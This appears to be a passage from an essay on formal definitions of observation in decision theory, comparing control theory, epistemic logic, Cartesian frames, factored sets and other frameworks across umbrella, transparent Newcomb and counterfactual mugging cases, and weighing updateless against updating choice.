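### A good sensor ignored and a poor one obeyed

These measures can rank two agents in opposite orders. Suppose rain and sun are equally likely each day. The first agent has a sensor that is right 99% of the time but carries an umbrella whatever the sensor reads. The second has a sensor that is right 60% of the time and carries an umbrella exactly when the sensor reads "rain".

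To compare Gramians, count rain as 1 and sun as −1. The average reading is then 0.98 times the weather for the first sensor and 0.2 times for the second, and squaring these numbers gives the Gramian for one reading. For Wolpert's accuracy, suppose that each agent answers questions about the weather by passing on its reading:

| Measure | Good sensor, ignored | Poor sensor, obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Gramian of the average reading | 0.96 | 0.04 |
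| γ | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| Wolpert's accuracy | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| Plasticity, in bits a day | 0 | 1 |
| Average points a day | 2.5 | 2 |

The Cartesian frame doesn't distinguish between the two agents if both can choose any policy based on their readings. Neither agent observes rain, because both sensors are sometimes wrong.

The last row uses the earlier scoring for umbrellas. The second agent scores less than the first even though it responds to its sensor every day. After a reading of "sun", the probability of rain is still 40%, and carrying the umbrella would gain 1 point on average, so the second agent would score higher if it ignored its sensor. The first agent could raise its score from 2.5 to about 4.9 by using its sensor.

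## When do the definitions disagree, and does it change what the agent should do?

Different graded measures can rank the same two agents in opposite orders, and exact definitions can disagree about whether a single agent observes something. Often the disagreement is only about how to use the word "observe". But in two puzzles about predictors, the definitions disagree about whether the agent observes the fact in front of it, and an agent that acts on what it sees earns far less on average than one that follows the policy it would have chosen beforehand.

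### Six cases

1. **Window.** An agent sees the weather through a window and can follow any of the four umbrella policies.
2. **Suitcase.** An agent packs a suitcase at night, with or without an umbrella, and sees the next morning's weather from a train.
3. **Watcher.** An agent has no choices at all.
4. **Transparent Newcomb.** An agent looks into a box that a predictor has either filled or left empty, depending on what it expected the agent to do.
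5. **Counterfactual mugging.** An honest predictor tells an agent how a coin landed and asks it for money.
6. **Own decision.** An agent is deciding whether to carry its umbrella, and the fact in question is what it will decide.

Some of the verdicts depend on how the modeller sets up the case. The table below rests on these choices:

- **Control theory:** the agent observes a fact if its different values lead to different readings.
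- **Epistemic logic:** the agent observes a fact if its local state settles it. The time is just before the agent acts, except in the suitcase case, where it is during the train journey. The possible runs include those of every policy.
- **POMDP:** the reading must make the agent certain of the fact.
- **Witsenhausen:** the fact must be in the information field of the decision, and the model must be playable.
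- **Wolpert:** a friend can ask about either value of the fact, and the agent answers from its reading. The answer affects nothing else.
- **Cartesian frames:** the rows are whole policies, and the worlds record the fact, the agent's act and any money it gets. The agent can choose any row, which Garrabrant and colleagues treat as the most basic assumption of the theory.
- **Factored sets:** there is a separate factor for each thing the agent can choose separately, and W, the partition for what the agent cares about, records the same things as the worlds.

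| Case | Observed | Not observed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Window | All seven | None | The agent sees the weather and can respond to it in any way |
| 2. Suitcase | Control theory, logic, POMDP, Wolpert | Witsenhausen, frames, factored sets | The agent learns the weather too late to use it |
| 3a. Watcher with a window | All seven | None | Information arrives, and there is no choice to make |
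| 3b. Watcher without a window | Frames, factored sets | Control theory, logic, POMDP, Witsenhausen, Wolpert | No information arrives, but there is still no choice to make |
| 4. Transparent Newcomb | Control theory, logic, Wolpert | Witsenhausen, frames, factored sets | The agent sees the contents, but its policy affects them. An ordinary POMDP can't express the case |
| 5. Counterfactual mugging | Control theory, logic, Wolpert | Witsenhausen, frames, factored sets | The agent learns how the coin fell, but its choice also matters if the coin falls the other way. An ordinary POMDP can't express the case |
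| 6. Own decision | Control theory, as a known input | The other six | The agent can't respond to a choice it hasn't made |

### Seeing without choosing

On the train, the passenger with the suitcase knows that it is raining and can tell a friend who phones. But the frame has only two rows, "pack" and "don't pack", and neither is "pack only if it will rain". In the factored set, packing is a single factor that matters in both rain and sun, so the passenger can't ignore either while packing. In the intrinsic model, the weather can't be in the field of the packing decision, because "pack only if it will rain" would then be one of the passenger's policies.

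These verdicts apply only to the packing decision. If the station has an umbrella stall, the passenger can decide whether to buy an umbrella based on whether it is raining. For that decision, the passenger observes the rain under all seven definitions.

Under frames and factored sets, the watcher observes the weather only because it has no choices, so the window makes no difference. The table assumes the watcher's answers are automatic. If the watcher can choose what to say, and the worlds record its words, a watcher without a window has two options, "always say rain" and "always say sun". It can't follow one when it rains and the other when it's sunny, so it no longer observes rain in the frame.

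The verdicts on the agent's own decision need qualification. Control theory doesn't test whether the agent can observe its decision, because it treats the decision as an input that the observer already has. In epistemic logic, the verdict changes if the only possible runs are those of one fixed policy. For Wolpert, the table treats the decision as the agent's answer, which the agent can't infer, by his first demon theorem. But if the answer and the act are separate, the agent can say "yes" and then carry the umbrella. By Wolpert's definition, it then infers its decision, just as the woman at the light switch infers the state of the lamp.

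### Transparent Newcomb

In this version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The small box holds $1,000, and the big one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the big box alone or take both. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), the predictor is right 99% of the time, and it fills the big box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone after seeing it full.

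A policy specifies what the agent does with a full box and what it does with an empty one:

| Big box full | Big box empty | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take it alone | Take it alone | Full, $1,000,000 | Empty, $0 | $990,000 |
| Take it alone | Take both | Full, $1,000,000 | Empty, $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take it alone | Empty, $0 | Full, $1,001,000 | $10,010 |
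| Take both | Take both | Empty, $1,000 | Full, $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

An agent that updates on what it sees takes both boxes whatever they contain, because this always gives it an extra $1,000. The predictor expects this and nearly always leaves the big box empty, so the agent averages $11,000. An agent that compares policies before it looks takes only the big box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, which averages $990,010. The predictor only has to be right more than about 50.03% of the time for this policy to beat always taking both.

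The two middle columns of the table form a Cartesian frame. Each column contains worlds where the big box is full and worlds where it is empty, so the agent doesn't observe the contents, even though it is looking at them. The factored set has three factors: whether the predictor is right, what the agent would do with a full box, and what it would do with an empty one. The contents depend on the first two factors, so the policy isn't orthogonal to the contents.

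But the agent's choice for an empty box doesn't affect the contents, and that choice makes no difference if the box is full. This part of the policy therefore counts as observing that the box is empty, in the factored-set sense, and the agent can safely assume the box is empty when choosing it. If the box is empty, the agent takes both boxes whether it updates or chooses a policy in advance. The two methods give different answers only for a full box.

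#### If the predictor predicts the act

In some versions of the problem, the predictor fills the big box if it expects the chooser to take that box alone, and the rule doesn't mention what the chooser sees. In the intrinsic model, a perfect predictor is a second agent that sees the chooser's act, while the chooser sees the box, like Alice and Bob when each sees the other's coat. There is no outcome if the chooser's policy is to take the big box alone only when it is empty, and there are two outcomes if the policy is to take it alone only when it is full.

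MacDermott and colleagues describe two ways around this. One, from the philosopher Christopher Meacham, rules out policies that would falsify the prediction. The other, which they use, makes the prediction depend on the agent's policy instead of its act, as in the version with the 99% predictor. Their approach gives an outcome even for an agent that would take the big box alone only when it is empty. The predictor expects this agent to take both boxes if the big one is full, and so leaves the big one empty. The agent then takes only the big box and gets nothing.

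A modeller can express this in the intrinsic model by splitting the chooser into two agents, one that decides what to do if the box is full and one that decides what to do if it is empty. The predictor sees the full-box decision. The contents can then be in the field of the empty-box decision, but not in the field of the full-box decision, because that decision determines them.

#### Why an ordinary POMDP can't express it

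In a POMDP, the next state depends on the current state and the agent's action, but here the contents depend on what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. A modeller can add the policy to the state, for example by making the agent choose a policy as its first action and letting the predictor read it. But the agent must then choose before it looks, and someone who favours updating objects to that.

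Some researchers in reinforcement learning let the environment respond directly to the policy. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues point out that their field had largely ignored such problems, and study how standard learning algorithms behave in them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an agent on the ordinary Newcomb's problem, in which the big box is closed. The predictor reads the probability that the agent's policy will take one box. The agent knew the rewards and consistently chose the best policy for predictors of different accuracy.

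#### If the predictor runs a simulation

What the agent knows may also depend on how the predictor works. If the predictor simulates the agent looking at a full box, an agent that sees a full box might be the simulation, so it doesn't know whether the real box is full. The table covers only predictors that don't run such a simulation.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies this possibility, beginning with the ordinary Newcomb's problem. If the agent is in the simulation, its act causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. An agent that gives equal probability to being real and being simulated therefore expects to gain 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 by taking only the closed box instead of both, even if it considers only what its act causes.

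They prove that, with suitable beliefs of this kind, causal decision theory can allow the policy that is best in advance whenever the predictor's behaviour is a differentiable function of the agent's policy. If a tiny change in the policy can make the predictor's behaviour jump, then in some cases no reasonable beliefs of this kind are enough.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the agent has no influence over what it learns. Omega, which is perfectly honest and can predict what people would do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails.

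| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying is clearly the better policy before the toss, but after tails it costs the agent $100 and brings it nothing. Nesov adds that the agent will never meet Omega again, so reputation gives it no reason to pay.

In the frame, heads and tails are separate columns, so the agent has no influence over the coin. But the agent can't observe how it landed, because that would require a row that matches "pay" on heads and "refuse" on tails, with $10,000 on heads and $0 on tails, and no such row exists. In the factored set, the agent's choice is orthogonal to the coin, but on heads it still determines how much money the agent gets. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* therefore counts the coin as unobserved, because the agent can't safely ignore heads.

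The ice-cream neighbour example is a smaller version of the same problem, and whether the agent observes the coin again depends on what the modeller includes. If the worlds and W leave out the money the agent gets on heads, the agent observes the coin under both definitions.

In the intrinsic model, a configuration records only what the agent actually does, but Omega's response on heads depends on what the agent would have done on tails. To describe Nesov's game, the modeller therefore has to treat the agent's willingness to pay as its act and leave the coin out of that act's field. If the coin were in the field, the agent could be willing on heads and unwilling on tails, and so collect the $10,000 without ever having to pay. That model is playable, but it isn't Nesov's game, because Omega would be rewarding the agent for its willingness on heads rather than on tails.

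An ordinary POMDP can't express the game either, because the game's reward on heads depends on the agent's policy for tails, and a POMDP's reward can depend only on the state and the act.

### Updating or choosing a policy in advance

This dispute differs from the one between causal and evidential decision theory. MacDermott and colleagues show that agents of both kinds take both boxes in transparent Newcomb, because an agent that already sees the contents learns nothing more about them from its choice. For the same reason, neither would pay Omega after tails.

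The alternative to updating is policy selection, which *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes as finding the best map from observations to actions and then doing what that map prescribes. Its supporters call it updateless because the agent picks the map without first updating on what it has seen. MacDermott and colleagues stress that choosing a whole policy isn't enough. An agent that first assumes the box is full and then picks the best policy will still take both boxes.

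#### The case for choosing in advance

The most obvious argument is financial. An updating agent that heard about transparent Newcomb beforehand would sign a contract to leave the small box behind whenever the big one is full, and that contract would be worth up to $979,010 to it on average. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent can get the same result without a contract by acting as it would have committed itself to act.

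Demski and Garrabrant give an example that needs no superhuman predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states the probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every game.

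When Alice holds a low card, keeping quiet costs her 25 cents and benefits an Alice who drew a high card. Demski and Garrabrant say the game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Bob only has to understand how Alice thinks, as friends and business rivals often do.

A symmetrical version of the mugging makes the case stronger. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid if the coin had landed the other way. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, an agent that always pays ends up $9,900 richer than one that never pays. However, an evidential agent might pay even after updating, because its decision on heads may be evidence of what it would have done on tails.

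An agent's designer has a further reason to prefer policy selection, because the designer has to choose before knowing what the agent will see. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* makes this argument with a blackmail case in which the better policy is to refuse to pay even after the blackmailer has released a computer virus. MacDermott and colleagues add that such cases may be common for AI systems, because other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's code.

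#### The case for updating

An agent that sees $1,000,000 in the box can take it alone or take it with another $1,000. Nothing it does now can empty the box. Agents that choose in advance are richer on average only because they see full boxes more often. Among agents looking at the same boxes, those that take both always leave with $1,000 more. An updating agent can therefore agree that it would have been better to be an agent that chooses in advance and still deny that it should leave the $1,000 behind.

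"In advance" is also vague. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal agent that plans at any time after its birth will still take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. To take only one, it would have to plan from the standpoint of somebody who exists before it does.

The best policy also depends on what the agent believed before it learned anything. One commenter on Nesov's post imagines "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is p. A policy of paying Omega then earns an average of $4,950 × (1 − p), and a policy of refusing earns an average of $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An agent that chooses its policy in advance must still take No-mega into account after it meets Omega, whereas an updating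 agent can then ignore No-mega.

Demski and Garrabrant call updateless decision theory elegant but warn that it makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every possible situation. An embedded agent is smaller than its world and can't do this.

#### What the two sides disagree about

Those who favour choosing in advance compare policies across all the worlds in which the agent might find itself, while those who favour updating compare acts in the worlds that are still possible given what it has seen. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers on Newcomb-type problems often say one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He proposes imagining that somebody enforces a theory across a whole population, then measuring how well the population does. In transparent Newcomb, this test would favour choosing in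 advance if the predictor responds to whichever theory people are made to follow. Someone who favours updating could reply that the test shows which theory is best to spread, not which act is rational for a person looking at a full box.

The definitions of observation can't settle what the agent should do in these puzzles, but they clarify which principle is in dispute. "Update on whatever you know" is controversial, because the agent knows the relevant fact in both puzzles. "You can safely assume whatever you observe" follows from a short calculation if "observe" has its factored-set meaning. The puzzles aren't counterexamples to it, because the agent doesn't observe the full box or the coin in that sense.

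### Doing the opposite of what one sees

Many of the impossibility results about self-observation rest on the same trick, an agent that does the opposite of what it sees:

| Setting | Contrary rule |
|---|---|
| Cartesian frames | If the event holds, take the option that prevents it; otherwise take the option that brings it about |
| Intrinsic model | Carry the umbrella if I don't carry it |
| Wolpert's first demon theorem | Answer "yes" exactly when my answer is "no" |
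| Knowledge-based programs | Set the bit to 1 if you know it will never be 1 |
| Newcomb with a perfect predictor of the act | Take the big box alone only if it is empty |

Suppose a fact has two possible values, and the agent's act determines which one holds, so that fact = f(act). The agent learns the fact before it acts and responds by some rule, so that act = g(fact). Together these give

fact = f(g(fact)).

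If the agent can use any rule g, it can pick one that makes f(g(fact)) always the opposite of the fact, so the equation has no solution.

Three things can't all be true: the act determines the fact, the agent learns the fact before it acts, and the agent can respond to it in any way. In Cartesian frames and the intrinsic model, the agent is free to respond in any way, so it can't observe the fact. In epistemic logic, an agent that knows its own act in advance does so because only one policy is possible, so it can't respond differently. Meacham's ban on some policies also limits the agent's freedom. MacDermott and colleagues let the agent look into the box and respond freely, but the contents then depend on its policy instead of on the act it performs after looking.

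Heymann and colleagues use the trick twice, once to prove that an agent can't see its own decision and once to prove that changing its policy can't change what it sees. Wolpert's second demon theorem splits the trick between two devices, one that tries to match the other's answer and one that tries to give the opposite.

Other limits on observation don't require a contrary agent. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) traces the limits of observability in control theory to mappings that send different states to the same data. In Breuer's theorem, likewise, two states of the world can leave the observer in the same state. Counterfactual mugging doesn't involve a contradiction either. A policy that won $10,000 on heads and paid nothing on tails would be consistent, but Omega doesn't offer it.

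### When the definitions agree

The definitions agree that an agent observes the weather if three conditions hold:

- **No influence.** Nothing the agent can do changes the weather.
- **No effect elsewhere.** What it would do in rain makes no difference in sun, and what it would do in sun makes no difference in rain.
- **Free response.** It can combine any act in rain with any act in sun.

We must also assume that the agent has at least two acts that lead to different worlds, which excludes the watcher, and that its act depends only on its local state.

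As in the umbrella stand example, an agent that can act differently in rain and sun must know which one it is in, and its readings must differ between the two. In a POMDP, those readings make the agent certain of the weather. The weather must also be in the agent's information field, because otherwise its action could not depend on the weather.

The agent also infers the weather in Wolpert's sense, if we treat its policy as the question and carrying the umbrella as "yes". "Carry only in rain" always gives the right answer to "Is it raining?", and "carry only in sun" always gives the right answer to "Is it sunny?" The frame has a row for every combination of acts, so rain is observable in it. In the factored set, the policy is orthogonal to the weather, the rain choice has no effect in sun, and the sun choice has no effect in rain. Separating the choices this way requires the modeller to give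 each its own factor.

Under the same conditions, it makes no difference whether an agent updates or chooses a policy in advance. Write z for what the agent sees, and δ(z) for what the policy δ tells it to do then. The average value of the policy is

V(δ) = Σ_z P(z) · V(z, δ(z)),

where P(z) is the probability of seeing z and V(z, δ(z)) is the average value of doing δ(z) after seeing it. Each term contains only one of the agent's acts. An agent that waits until it has seen z and then picks the best act is therefore following the policy with the highest total. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses this argument to prove that a rule that is best on average in advance remains best once the data are in, except perhaps for data that have no chance of occurring.

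Three of the cases show how the argument can fail:

- In transparent Newcomb, P(z) depends on the policy. The probability of seeing a full box is 99% if the agent would take it alone and 1% if it would take both.
- In counterfactual mugging, the value of heads depends on what the agent would do on tails.
- With the suitcase, the passenger can't choose separately for rain and sun. The best acts are to have an umbrella in rain and not in sun, but no available policy does both.

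The formula also assumes that the agent maximises an average, using a single set of beliefs. Some statisticians instead use minimax rules, which guard against the worst case. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* shows that such rules can prescribe acts that are hard to justify once the data are known, even in ordinary problems with no predictor.
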